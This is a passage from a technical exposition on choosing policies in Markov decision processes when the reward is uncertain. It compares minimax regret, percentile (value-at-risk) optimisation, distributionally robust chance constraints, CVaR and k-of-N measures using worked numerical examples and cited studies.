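The earlier agent that must make a fixed choice between A and C takes C, because its maximum regret is 7 and A's is 8. Adding an action D that returns −20, 12 and −40 under the three rewards raises the best return under reward 2 from 6 to 12, which adds 6 to the regrets of A and C under that reward.

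| Action | Regret under reward 1 | Regret under reward 2 | Regret under reward 3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 30 | 0 | 43 | 43 |

The agent now takes A, even though D is a terrible choice and the returns of A and C are the same as before. The effect remains when the agent can randomise. The best mixture still gives D no weight, but the probability of A rises from 7/15 to 9/11.

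Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrates it with a customer who, on seeing that the butcher has geese, asks for a duck instead of a chicken. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three actions, but no longer indifferent between two of them once the third is removed. No fixed preference order can produce that pattern. Maximin never produces it, because an action's lowest return doesn't depend on which other actions are available.

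Comparing policies two at a time by maximum regret can produce a cycle. Suppose X returns 0, 1 and 3 under three reward functions, Y returns 3, 0 and 1, and Z returns 1, 3 and 0. Between X and Y, the maximum regrets are 3 and 2, so Y wins. Z beats Y and X beats Z by the same margin.

Anderson and Zachary show how someone could exploit the effect. If an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, that person can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding another option that is very good in that scenario and poor in all the others. In the running example, C is best under reward 3. Adding an action that returns −5, −5 and 11 raises the maximum regrets of A and B to 16 and 10 but that of C only to 8, so C replaces B as the minimax-regret choice. This is a practical worry where interested parties propose the options. For example, Britain's National Grid uses a regret analysis each year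 to help decide which reinforcements of the electricity network to begin, and a firm that proposes projects has an interest in which ones are chosen.

### Replies to the objection

The best reply for planning problems is that the flow constraints fix the set of policies, so no one has to propose the options. These constraints don't involve the reward, so the set stays the same while the agent learns more about the reward, and the reversal can't occur.

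The reply works for a fixed MDP, but designers change their models. Suppose an engineer disables D as a precaution because it could be disastrous. The agent then switches from A to C, even though it was never going to take D. Few engineers would expect or want this. The reversal is therefore a real defect when people compare versions of a system with different available actions, but a minor one when the set of actions is fixed.

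Another reply is that D is relevant after all, because it shows how much the agent could have achieved under reward 2. This is persuasive if someone will later judge the agent against the best that was possible, but less so if the reward measures everything the user cares about, since A and C give the user the same as before.

In reply, Savage concedes that nobody claims the rule selects the best act. He treats it as a rule of thumb for cases where the person has no usable probabilities and so no clear idea of what "best" means. He adds that the reversal looks natural for a group. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available. He was more severe by the second edition, whose 1971 preface lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of conventional statistics.

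Anderson and Zachary prove that, among rules that minimise a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets, only averaging avoids the problem when there are at least three options. Improving a third option under one reward can raise the regrets of two others under that reward by the same amount. If the ranking of those two must stay the same after every such change, the rule has to rank options by a weighted sum of their regrets. The weights act as probabilities, and minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. An agent that bases its choice on regrets and insists on full independence must therefore plan for the average reward.

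*A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) tries to repair the rule by iterating it. The iterated rule has eight desirable properties, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions, and Nordbrock gives examples to show that the conditions are necessary. Anderson and Zachary consider measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which blocks their method of rigging the choice. But an MDP has infinitely many randomised policies, so using a median would require deciding how to count them.

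Others accept a weaker condition. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) derives minimax regret from axioms and extends one version of the rule to option sets that include every randomisation, as in an MDP. Under one of the axioms, adding an option that never beats the best existing option in any circumstances can't change the choice unless the agent chooses the new option itself. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition for a version of the rule that remains consistent over time. Stoye's condition doesn't cover D, because D is the best action under reward 2. In an MDP, then, only a new policy that is optimal for some feasible reward can make the agent switch from one existing policy to another. Stoye treats these remaining reversals as evidence that the decision-maker lacks definite probabilities, which is the problem the rule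 is meant to address.

### Scale and plausibility

Regret depends on the unit of each reward but not on its zero point. Multiplying all the returns under reward 3 by k makes the maximum regret 8k for A and the larger of 2 and 2k for B, and leaves it at 7 for C. Among fixed choices, A is best for k below 0.25, B for k between 0.25 and 3.5, and C for k above 3.5. Minimax regret, like averaging, therefore requires the candidate rewards to be on a common scale.

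Minimax regret also ignores how plausible each reward is. Savage, writing in the 1950s, imagined an even bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, a person should toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, although almost anyone at the time would gladly have bet against obsolescence. In the running example, B is still the choice even if reward 3 has a probability of one in a million, although A has no regret under the other two rewards.

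Minimising the largest regret can also improve the worst case slightly while making other cases much worse. Savage describes a person who estimates a coin's probability of heads from 100,000 tosses and loses the square of the error. The obvious estimate is the observed share of heads. The minimax estimate is slightly closer to one half, which reduces the largest expected loss by about 0.6%. But it does worse than the observed share whenever the true probability is more than about 0.04 from one half. At 0.6 its expected loss is 3.5% higher, and if the coin always lands heads, only the observed share is exactly right. Preferring the minimax estimate makes sense only for someone who is fairly sure that the coin is close to fair, which is itself a judgement of probability.

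For these reasons Savage defended the rule mainly where the minimax loss is small compared with what the alternatives could lose. The person can then defend the chosen act against any rival by pointing to the most it can lose. If δ is large, the guarantee is weak, and the agent would do better to ask for more information to narrow the feasible set.

### Using regret with a prior

A planner who does have a reward posterior can treat regret as a random quantity. Xu and Mannor proposed minimising a combination of its mean and its variance,

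(1 − w) · E[Reg(f, r)] + w · Var[Reg(f, r)],

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 0 this is planning for the average reward. A larger w favours policies whose shortfall is predictable.

If v(r) is the best achievable return under reward r, the regret of a policy with frequencies f is v(r) − f · r. The mean regret is linear in f, and the variance is a convex quadratic function of f. With N sampled rewards, the agent solves N ordinary MDPs to find the values v(r), then one convex quadratic program over the frequencies. Minimax regret is much harder to compute when the set of feasible rewards is a general polytope.

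In the running example, the mean regrets of A, B and C are 0.8, 1.7 and 5.1, and the variances are 5.76, 0.21 and 6.09. Among the fixed choices, A is best if w is below about 0.14, B is best above that, and C is never best. C's return is always 3, so a rule that penalised variation in the return would not penalise C. But its regret varies more than that of A or B, because the best achievable return varies.

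Variance is a crude measure of risk, though, because it penalises unexpectedly small regrets as well as large ones. Suppose there are two equally likely rewards, and one policy has a regret of 10 under both while another has 0 under one and 10 under the other. The second policy is never worse, but its regret has mean 5 and variance 25, while the first policy's has mean 10 and variance 0. Any planner with w above 1/6 therefore prefers the first policy. A criterion that depends only on the bad tail of the distribution doesn't have this fault.

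## Guaranteeing a return with a chosen probability

A planner with a reward posterior may want a guarantee like maximin's, but without letting every far-fetched reward influence the choice. *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (Delage and Mannor, 2007) proposed a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. The planner picks a tail fraction ε, such as 0.05, and the agent follows the policy that guarantees the highest return with probability at least 1 − ε.

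### The percentile criterion

As an optimisation problem, the criterion is

maximise y over f and y, subject to Pr(f · r ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε,

where r follows the posterior and f satisfies the flow constraints. A condition that must hold with a given probability is a chance constraint, so this is a chance-constrained program. For a fixed policy, the largest y that satisfies the constraint is the policy's percentile value. In finance the same quantity has the name value at risk, or VaR.

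In the running example, ε = 0.05 is too small to leave out any reward, because even reward 3 has probability 0.1. Each action's percentile value is then its lowest return, and the agent takes C. With ε = 0.25, the agent can leave out reward 3 but not reward 2, so it takes A, which returns at least 6 with probability 0.9.

| Tail fraction | Percentile value of A | Percentile value of B | Percentile value of C | Choice |
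|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε below 0.1 | −5 | 1 | 3 | C |
| ε from 0.1 to just under 0.4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | A |
| ε of 0.4 or more | 10 | 8 | 3 | A |

The choice jumps from C to A at ε = 0.1, and no value of ε selects B. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues note in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2021) that ε = 0 gives the worst case and ε = 0.5 the median, and that small positive values such as 0.05 are common in practice. Such a jump matters most when ε is close to the probability of a bad reward. If that probability is 0.1 and an algorithm estimates it from 100 posterior samples, the estimate has a standard error of 0.03, so with ε = 0.1 sampling error alone can decide between A and C.

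Behzadian and colleagues argue that a percentile value such as y gives the people responsible for a policy a figure they can act on, because if it is too low, they can collect more data or try another method before they deploy the policy. A planner who reports only the estimated average is likely to disappoint, since picking the policy with the best estimate adds a bias: a policy can look best through lucky errors. Estimates can be noisy even with a lot of data. Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty*, gives the example of a clothing retailer that mails catalogues to 1.7 million customers. Mannor and colleagues estimated a model with 64 states from 250 sub-samples of the data, and the estimated value varied with a standard deviation of $2 even though each sub-sample had 657,000 observations.

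If one policy returns at least as much as another under every reward, its percentile value is at least as high, which a variance penalty doesn't ensure. Unlike its maximum regret, a policy's percentile value doesn't depend on which other policies are available, so adding a bad option can't reverse the ranking of two others. But the percentile criterion, like maximin, depends on the zero point of each reward. With ε = 0.05, adding 20 to every return under reward 3 makes the agent switch from C to A. The percentile value also doesn't depend on how bad the returns in the excluded tail are.

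### Gaussian rewards

Delage and Mannor showed that the problem becomes tractable when the posterior is Gaussian, although percentile optimisation is NP-hard in general. Let μ be the vector of mean rewards and Σ the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each reward and the covariance of each pair. The return f · r is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with mean f · μ and standard deviation

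σ(f) = √(fᵀΣf).

A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean minus z standard deviations with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting Φ(z) = 1 − ε gives the percentile value of the policy directly, and the agent's problem becomes

maximise f · μ − z σ(f) over f, subject to the flow constraints, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.05, z is about 1.645. The second term is the only difference from planning for the mean reward. Since σ(f) is the length of the vector Σ^½ f, the problem is a second-order cone program, a convex problem in which the length of a vector may not exceed a linear function. Standard solvers handle such problems efficiently.

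The method needs ε to be at most 0.5. Below 0.5, z is positive, so the objective is concave and any local maximum is the global one. At 0.5, z is zero and the agent maximises the mean, which for a Gaussian is also the median. Above 0.5, z is negative, so the objective favours policies with more uncertain returns, and the problem is no longer convex.

Suppose two options have independent Gaussian returns. One has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 6 and standard deviation 2. With ε = 0.05, they score 5 − 1.645 = 3.36 and 6 − 3.29 = 2.71. A policy that gives the safer option a weight of 0.7 has mean 5.3 and standard deviation √(0.7² × 1 + 0.3² × 4) = 0.92, so it scores 3.78, more than either option alone. The best weight, about 0.69, gives almost the same score.

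The mixture scores better because the errors in the two rewards partly cancel, as they do in a diversified portfolio of shares. This improvement would disappear if the returns were perfectly correlated, because the mixture's standard deviation would then be 1.3 and its score 3.16, below that of the safer option. The planner can distinguish these cases with the covariance matrix, but not with a separate interval for each reward.

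The score of 3.78 also assumes that the policy runs many times, so that 70% of the runs use the safer option. If the agent draws one of the two options once and keeps it, the chance of a return below 3.78 is about 12%, not 5%.

Real posteriors may be far from Gaussian, since those learned from behaviour often have several peaks. The formula can then give a value that is too low or too high. A return that is equally likely to be 0 or 10 has a percentile value of 0 at ε = 0.05, but the formula gives −3.22. The formula would therefore rank this return below a guaranteed return of 0, even though it is never worse, which is the same fault that variance penalties have. A return that is −20 with probability 0.06 and otherwise 10 has a percentile value of −20, but the formula gives −3.5, which is much too high.

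### Replacing machines

Delage and Mannor tested the criterion on the maintenance of a large number of identical machines. A machine passes through 50 states as it ages. Before the last state, repairing it costs 130 on average, with a variance of 1, and running it costs almost nothing. In state 50, repairing it costs 130 on average, with a variance of 20, while leaving it unrepaired costs 100 on average, but with a variance of 800. The uncertain costs are the same for every machine, so owning more machines doesn't reduce the risk.

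They compared a policy that ignores the uncertainty, a worst-case policy and a percentile policy. Mannor's slides give enough of the set-up to work out how the options differ. The table is for machines that have just reached state 49, with a discount factor of 0.8 and the small running costs left out. Its last column gives the cost that each policy stays below with probability 0.99.

| Policy from state 49 | Average discounted cost | Cost at the 99% level |
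|---|---|---|
| Repair at once | 130 | 132.3 |
| Wait, then repair in state 50 | 104 | 112.3 |
| Wait, then leave unrepaired | 80 | 132.6 |
| Wait, then repair 90% of the machines | 101.6 | 110.8 |

The policy that leaves a tenth of the machines unrepaired is best under the percentile criterion, because it saves money on average and adds little to the spread. Repairing at once gives almost the same 99% guarantee as never repairing, but costs 50 more on average.

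*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes a later version of the experiment, with slightly different variances and 10,000 runs. The policy that ignored uncertainty never repaired a machine and had an average discounted cost of 0.0018. The worst-case policy repaired in state 49 and had an average cost of 0.0029. These averages are tiny because the costs arise about 48 steps after the start. For example, a cost of 100 in state 50 has a discounted value of 100 × 0.8⁴⁹, or 0.0018.

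A third policy in that experiment waited until state 50 and then always repaired, at an average cost of 0.0023. It came from an extension of Xu and Mannor's rule, which maximises the average return under the least favourable distribution. Their method uses nested sets of parameters to describe what is known, each with its own probability of containing the true values. This policy doesn't optimise a percentile, but it reaches a similar compromise between the other two policies. The argument for it is the narrower spread of its costs, since a policy that maximises the average return will always have the best average.

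### When the distribution is itself uncertain

The cone program takes the posterior as given, but the posterior may be wrong. A planner can instead require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in some set. The problem becomes

maximise y, subject to Pr(f · r ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε under every distribution in the set.

Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, studied several such sets. Their moment sets restrict only the mean and covariance of the rewards. In one version both are known exactly, in another the covariance has only an upper bound, and in the most cautious version the mean is uncertain as well. If the rewards can take any real values, all three lead to a cone program of the same form as before,

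maximise f · μ − κ σ(f),

with a larger multiplier κ in place of z.

When the mean and covariance are known exactly, a classical inequality gives the multiplier. A random variable falls k or more standard deviations below its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + k²), whatever its distribution, and some distribution attains this bound. Setting the bound equal to ε gives κ = √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.36 for ε = 0.05. In the example with two options, the best guaranteed level falls from 3.78 to 1.32. A planner with a Gaussian posterior would use a multiplier this large only if ε were about 1 in 150,000, so knowing that the distribution is roughly bell-shaped allows a much higher guarantee.

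Knowing more about the rewards can also make the problem harder to solve. When the rewards are known to be nonnegative, Nguyen and colleagues obtain a copositive program, and no efficient method is known for solving such programs in general.

Other sets contain all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution. The distance is measured by a divergence, which compares the probabilities of the same outcomes under the two distributions. Suppose the true distribution may differ from the reference by up to 0.02 in the probability of any event. The probability of falling short of y could then be 0.02 higher than under the reference, so a planner who wants ε = 0.05 should plan with ε = 0.03 under the reference distribution. Nguyen and colleagues obtain a cone program for four kinds of divergence when the reference is Gaussian.

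Divergences ignore how far apart the outcomes are. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, argue that divergence sets may therefore include distributions that are too extreme. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The planner guards against every distribution within Wasserstein distance θ of the reference distribution.

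Their main result is that the robust problem is the ordinary percentile problem with some ε′ ≤ ε in place of ε, so this extra caution amounts to a smaller tail fraction. The result requires that the reference distribution be Gaussian or, more generally, elliptical, and that distances between rewards be measured in the standard deviations given by Σ.

The reason is easiest to see from the adversary's side. The cheapest way to make a policy miss the level y more often is to take the outcomes just above y and move them down to it. If y lies η standard deviations below the mean, raising the probability of a shortfall to ε takes, for a Gaussian reference,

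η(Φ(η) − (1 − ε)) − φ(z) + φ(η)

units of work, where φ is the standard normal density and z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) as before. The policy can guarantee y if this work is at least θ. The smallest such η replaces z in the cone program, and ε′ = 1 − Φ(η). An algorithm can find η by repeatedly halving an interval.

With ε = 0.05 and a radius of θ = 0.01, η is about 2.15 and ε′ about 0.016. An average shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation is therefore enough to reduce the tail fraction by about two-thirds, because the adversary shifts only the few outcomes just above y.

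For a given ε, each radius corresponds to exactly one ε′, so Ruan and colleagues tune only the tail fraction in their experiments. A planner who distrusts the posterior can do the same by choosing a smaller ε, but this protects against only some kinds of error. Since Σ sets the unit of distance, even a small change to a reward that the posterior treats as almost certain counts as a large distance. If the posterior is overconfident about that reward, the Wasserstein set does little to correct it.

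The equivalence also relies on the smooth reference distribution. When Nguyen and colleagues instead used a Wasserstein set around a finite list of samples, they obtained a cone program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs are much harder to solve in general, and posteriors over rewards usually come as lists of samples.

### Combining the average with a percentile

A planner may care about both typical performance and the guarantee. The return-risk model of Ruan and colleagues maximises a weighted sum of the two,

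w × (worst-case average return) + (1 − w) × (worst-case percentile value),

where w lies between 0 and 1 and each worst case is over a Wasserstein set. For the average return, the worst case subtracts θ‖f‖ from f · μ, the same kind of penalty that Gadot and colleagues derived for a ball of rewards. The whole problem is again a cone program:

maximise f · μ − wθ‖f‖ − (1 − w) η σ(f).

In the running example, without the Wasserstein sets and with ε = 0.05, the agent takes C if w is below about 0.37, A if w is above about 0.87, and B in between. With a weighted sum, the agent can therefore choose B, which it never chooses under the percentile criterion alone.

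*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* compares its return-risk model with four others on random MDPs and on machine replacement. Each method learned from 100 to 500 sampled rewards, and each test ran 100 times. The measures were each policy's average return and its percentile values at ε = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. On the random MDPs, the pure percentile model had better percentile values than the robust average model but a lower average return. The return-risk model did at least as well as both on every measure, and the worst-case model did poorly on most.

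This result is weaker than it looks because the return-risk model contains the other two as special cases. The researchers chose its settings by cross-validation, so it should match the other two whenever the tuning works. The return-risk model also achieved higher percentile values than the method of Brown and colleagues, but the test favoured it because it optimises percentiles, while their method optimises the average over the tail.

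Ruan and colleagues also argue that percentiles are easier to estimate than tail averages. They gave a decision-maker 1,000 samples of two rewards, one of which was always better by a fixed amount. The rewards had fat tails, meaning extreme values were fairly common. The decision-maker identified the better reward more often by its estimated percentile than by its estimated tail average, and the advantage grew as the tails became fatter. This is a good reason to use percentiles when data on rewards are scarce. It matters less when a computer can easily draw more samples from a posterior.

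General-purpose solvers become slow on large problems. With 160 states and 160 actions, a commercial solver took 444 seconds on the return-risk program, while the researchers' algorithm took 168 seconds and came within 0.4% of the best value. With 40 states and 40 actions, the solver was faster, taking 0.6 seconds compared with 2.8 for the algorithm.

### Worst-case planning as a lower bound

Maximin planning offers another way to obtain a probabilistic guarantee, and it works with any posterior. Let U be a credible set, which contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − ε. For any policy, the true return is at least the lowest return over U whenever the true reward is in U. So

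min over r ∈ U of f · r ≤ the percentile value of f.

The maximin value over U is therefore a lower bound on the best percentile value. Wiesemann and colleagues use this reasoning when they plan for the worst case over a confidence region.

For any single policy, the bound is exact when the set consists of all rewards under which the policy reaches its percentile value. Percentile planning is therefore maximin planning in which the agent also chooses which rewards to leave out, up to a total probability of ε. In the running example with ε = 0.25, leaving out reward 3 raises the maximin value from 3 to 6, which is the best percentile value. However, the best set depends on the policy, and the planner usually has to fix the set before choosing a policy.

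When many rewards are uncertain, a credible set chosen without regard to the policy can give a very loose bound. For a Gaussian posterior, the natural credible set is an ellipsoid around the mean. Its worst case gives f · μ − c σ(f), the same expression as before but with a multiplier c that grows with the number of rewards. With ε = 0.05, c is 2.45 for two rewards and 8.2 for 50, whereas the percentile criterion uses 1.645 in both cases. The ellipsoid's multiplier is larger because the ellipsoid has to contain the whole reward vector, while the guarantee concerns only one weighted sum of its entries.

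The machine replacement problem shows how this can change a policy. A 99% ellipsoid for all 100 costs extends 11.65 standard deviations from the mean. If a planner assumes that each cost takes its own highest value in that region, then from state 49, repairing at once costs at most 141.7, while waiting to repair in state 50 costs up to 145.7 after discounting. The planner therefore repairs early, which is a poor choice by the 99% criterion that the region was meant to satisfy.

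Most attempts to tighten such bounds concern uncertain transitions, where no equivalent of the Gaussian cone program is available. Behzadian and colleagues found that the volume of a set matters less than its span, the range of expected next-state values under the transition probabilities in the set. Their algorithm first solves the MDP with average transition probabilities to learn which next states are valuable. It then makes the sets narrow in the direction that affects value, and resizes them so that they still contain the true transition probabilities with the required probability. The algorithm builds a separate set for each state-action pair, so it divides ε among all the pairs, which Behzadian and colleagues acknowledge becomes impractical when there are many.

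Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid building sets. In their example, an agent moves once, with uncertain probabilities, to one of three final states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. With ε = 0.2, a standard credible set guarantees a return of 0.025, less than a fifth of the true percentile value. They give that value as 0.17, though an exact calculation from their distribution gives about 0.15.

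An alternative is to apply the percentile inside the Bellman recursion. For each available action, take the chosen percentile of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of the current state is the highest of these percentiles. An algorithm can estimate this value from posterior samples, and the resulting bound is tighter than the one from credible sets.

For uncertain rewards, applying a percentile at every step would still be too cautious. Suppose a policy visits 16 states once each, without discounting, and their rewards have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1. With ε = 0.05, a step-by-step calculation subtracts 1.645 at each visit, or 26.3 in total. The standard deviation of the whole return is √16 = 4, so the cone program subtracts 1.645 × 4, or about 6.6.

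## Maximising the average of the worst outcomes

The percentile value of a policy doesn't depend on how bad its returns are beyond the cut-off. In the running example with ε = 0.25, a percentile agent takes A, and it would still do so if A returned −5,000 under reward 3 instead of −5. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction ε of the probability over rewards, so every return in the tail affects it. For A, the worst quarter of the probability consists of reward 3, with probability 0.1, and another 0.15 from reward 2. Its CVaR is therefore

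(0.1 × (−5) + 0.15 × 6) / 0.25 = 1.6.

The same calculation gives 3.4 for B and 3 for C, so the agent takes B. If A returned −5,000 under reward 3, its CVaR would be about −1,996.

Only half of reward 2's probability counts here, because the rest lies outside the worst quarter. A simpler definition averages all the returns at or below the percentile value. The two definitions give the same value for a continuous distribution, but they can differ for a list of sampled rewards. Here the simpler one would count all of reward 2's probability and give A a value of 3.25. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) compares several definitions of CVaR, also called expected shortfall, and shows that carelessly chosen ones can lose coherence, the property that makes the measure attractive.

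With the exact definition, CVaR changes continuously with ε.

| Tail fraction | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5 | 1 | 3 | C |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3 | B |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3 | B |
| 0.75 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3 | A |
| 1 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 3 | A |

The agent takes C for ε below 0.2, B from there to 0.55, and A above that, whereas a percentile agent never takes B.

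### Coherence

In finance, a measure of risk is coherent if it meets four conditions, stated here for returns. A policy that does at least as well as another under every reward must score at least as high. Adding the same amount to every return must raise the score by that amount, and doubling every return must double the score. Finally, the score of the sum of two uncertain returns must be at least the sum of their scores, so combining them never creates extra risk. CVaR meets all four conditions, but the percentile value fails the last.

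Suppose there are three possible rewards, with probabilities 0.04, 0.04 and 0.92. Policy X returns −100 under the first and 10 otherwise, and policy Y returns −100 under the second and 10 otherwise. With ε = 0.05, both have a percentile value of 10, because the −100 return has a probability of only 0.04. An even mixture of the two returns −45 under either of the first two rewards, which have a total probability of 0.08, so its percentile value is −45. The CVaR is −78 for X and for Y but −45 for the mixture, so an agent maximising CVaR prefers the mixture.

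The percentile criterion ranks X above the mixture. This is reasonable if every shortfall is equally bad, for instance because the operator loses its licence whenever the return is below 10. In that case, the mixture doubles the chance of losing the licence. But if a return of −100 is worse than −45, this ranking fails to account for an important difference.

Coherence also makes the best policy easier to compute, because the third and fourth conditions together make CVaR concave in the occupancy frequencies. This means that a mixture of two policies scores at least the weighted average of their scores, so a search for the best policy can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

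### A linear program for sampled rewards

The definition seems to require sorting the returns, and their order may change with the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a formula that avoids this, and their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), covers discrete distributions. For rewards r₁, …, r_N with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, it is

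CVaR(f) = max over σ of [ σ − (1/ε) Σᵢ pᵢ max(σ − f · rᵢ, 0) ].

The sum is the average shortfall below a trial level σ. Raising σ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and to the shortfall under every reward whose return is below σ, so the subtracted second term grows by that amount times Pr(f · r < σ)/ε. The expression therefore rises while the probability of a return below σ is less than ε and falls once it is more than ε, so the maximum is at the percentile value.

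At that level, the worst fraction ε consists of every return below σ, plus enough returns equal to σ to make up the fraction. Its average is σ minus the total shortfall, weighted by probability, divided by ε, as in the formula. For A with ε = 0.25, the best σ is 6. Only reward 3 gives a return below σ, with a shortfall of 11, so the average is 6 − (0.1 × 11)/0.25 = 1.6.

Since the formula is already a maximum over σ, the agent can maximise over σ and f together. Brown and colleagues use this to plan under a reward posterior. With a variable zᵢ for the shortfall under each sampled reward, the problem is

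maximise σ − (1/ε) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ over f, σ and z,

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − f · rᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and the flow constraints with f ≥ 0.

The objective penalises each zᵢ, so at the optimum each zᵢ equals its shortfall. The objective and constraints are linear, and the program has only N + 1 more variables than the program for a known reward. The posterior can have any shape. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

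The program also gives a percentile guarantee, because a policy's percentile value is never below its CVaR. For a Gaussian posterior, the CVaR is

f · μ − (φ(z)/ε) σ(f), with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε),

where σ(f) is again the standard deviation of the return. With ε = 0.05 the multiplier is 2.06, compared with 1.645 for the percentile value. A percentile planner with ε of about 0.02 would use the same multiplier and choose the same policy. With Gaussian rewards, then, the two criteria differ only in how the planner sets ε, and the choice between them matters only for posteriors of other shapes.

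Like maximin and the percentile, CVaR depends on the zero point of each reward. Adding 20 to every return under reward 3 makes the agent with ε = 0.25 switch from B to A. Subtracting a fixed number from the return under each reward can remove this dependence, and the program stays linear. If the number is the demonstrator's return, the agent maximises the CVaR of its margin over the demonstrator, which Brown and colleagues call the baseline regret version. If it is the best achievable return, the agent minimises the average of its worst regrets, but it must first solve N ordinary MDPs.

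### Mixing the average with the tail

Like maximin, CVaR ignores improvements in the good cases. With ε = 0.25, B's CVaR stays at 3.4 however high its return under reward 1 is, because reward 1 is outside the tail. Brown and colleagues therefore maximise a weighted sum,

w × (average return) + (1 − w) × CVaR.

*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) studies the same objective for uncertain transitions and calls it soft-robust. In the running example with ε = 0.25, the agent takes B if w is below two-thirds and A if w is above two-thirds.

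A result from Lobo and colleagues explains how w and ε work together. The weighted sum equals the lowest average return over all probability distributions q on the sampled rewards that satisfy

w pᵢ ≤ qᵢ ≤ (w + (1 − w)/ε) pᵢ for every i.

So the agent plans as if an adversary could reweight the posterior within limits. If w = 1 or ε = 1, the limits force q = p and the agent maximises the average return. If w = 0 and ε is no larger than the smallest pᵢ, the adversary can put all the probability on any single reward, so the agent solves the maximin problem over the list. With intermediate settings such as w = 0 and ε = 0.25, no probability can more than quadruple. Against A, the adversary then raises reward 3 from 0.1 to 0.4 and gives the remaining 0.6 to reward 2, for an average of 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 6 = 1.6. With w = 0.5, the adversary must leave reward 1 at least half of its original probability,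 so good performance under likely rewards always counts towards the average.

This also makes the criterion a case of Xu and Mannor's rule, which applies maximin to a set of mean rewards.

Brown and colleagues tested the mix on a small machine-replacement problem with four states. The cost of leaving a machine alone had a low average but a tail that grew longer as the machine aged. They drew 2,000 cost functions and set ε = 0.01. An agent that maximised the average never replaced parts. As w fell, it began to replace them with some probability, and at w = 0 it always did so in the oldest state and sometimes in the two before it. CVaR improved greatly for a small loss in average return. At these settings, though, the tail contains only 20 of the 2,000 samples.

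### The k-of-N measures

Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, changed the objective instead of restricting the posterior to Gaussians as Delage and Mannor had done. They assumed only that the planner can sample from the posterior. They considered every criterion that takes a weighted average of a policy's percentile values over all tail fractions from 0 to 1. Equal weights give the average return. Putting all the weight on one fraction gives the percentile criterion, which becomes the worst case when that fraction is 0. CVaR spreads the weight evenly from 0 to ε.

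The k-of-N measures score a policy by drawing N rewards from the posterior and averaging the policy's returns under the k rewards where it does worst. The score is the expected value of that average over repeated draws. It equals the average return when k = N and is close to the worst case when k = 1 and N is large. In the running example, the 1-of-5 scores are about 1.8 for A, 3.6 for B and 3 for C, so the agent takes B, but under 1-of-10 it takes C.

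The weight at tail fraction η is proportional to the chance that fewer than k of the other N − 1 samples fall below η. It is highest at η = 0 and declines smoothly, whereas the weight in CVaR cuts off sharply. The 1-of-5 measure puts a third of its weight outside the worst 20% of outcomes, while 10-of-50 puts about a ninth there. As N grows with k/N fixed, the k-of-N measure approaches CVaR with ε = k/N. It never scores a policy below this CVaR, because it multiplies a reward's probability by at most N/k.

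Chen and Bowling treat the problem as a zero-sum game. Chance draws N rewards, an adversary keeps k of them, and chance picks one of the k to be the true reward. The agent acts without seeing any of these choices, and an equilibrium policy of the game maximises the k-of-N measure. Their algorithm repeatedly samples N rewards, evaluates the current policy under each, picks at random one of the k under which the policy does worst, and adjusts the policy towards actions that would have done better under that reward.

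They prove that with high probability the policy comes within any chosen margin of the optimum. When only the rewards are uncertain, the time required is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. The bound is far too loose to use for choosing the number of iterations. For a problem with 9 states, 3 actions and 3 steps, it gives about 14 trillion iterations for a margin of 1% of the range of returns and a 5% chance of failure.

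Another theorem extends the guarantee to any reasonably smooth weights that never increase with the tail fraction. This condition works because any such set of weights is a mixture of CVaRs with different values of ε, and a mixture of concave functions is concave. The percentile criterion violates the condition by giving one fraction all the weight and the worse ones none. Chen and Bowling conjecture that some form of the condition is also necessary.

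They tested the algorithm on a simulated diabetes problem in which a patient chooses an insulin dose at each of three meals. Both rewards and transitions were uncertain. On more than 10,000 sampled models, the 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst fifth of cases and worse in the good ones, as expected from its sharper cut-off. A planner therefore has to choose N as well as the ratio k/N.

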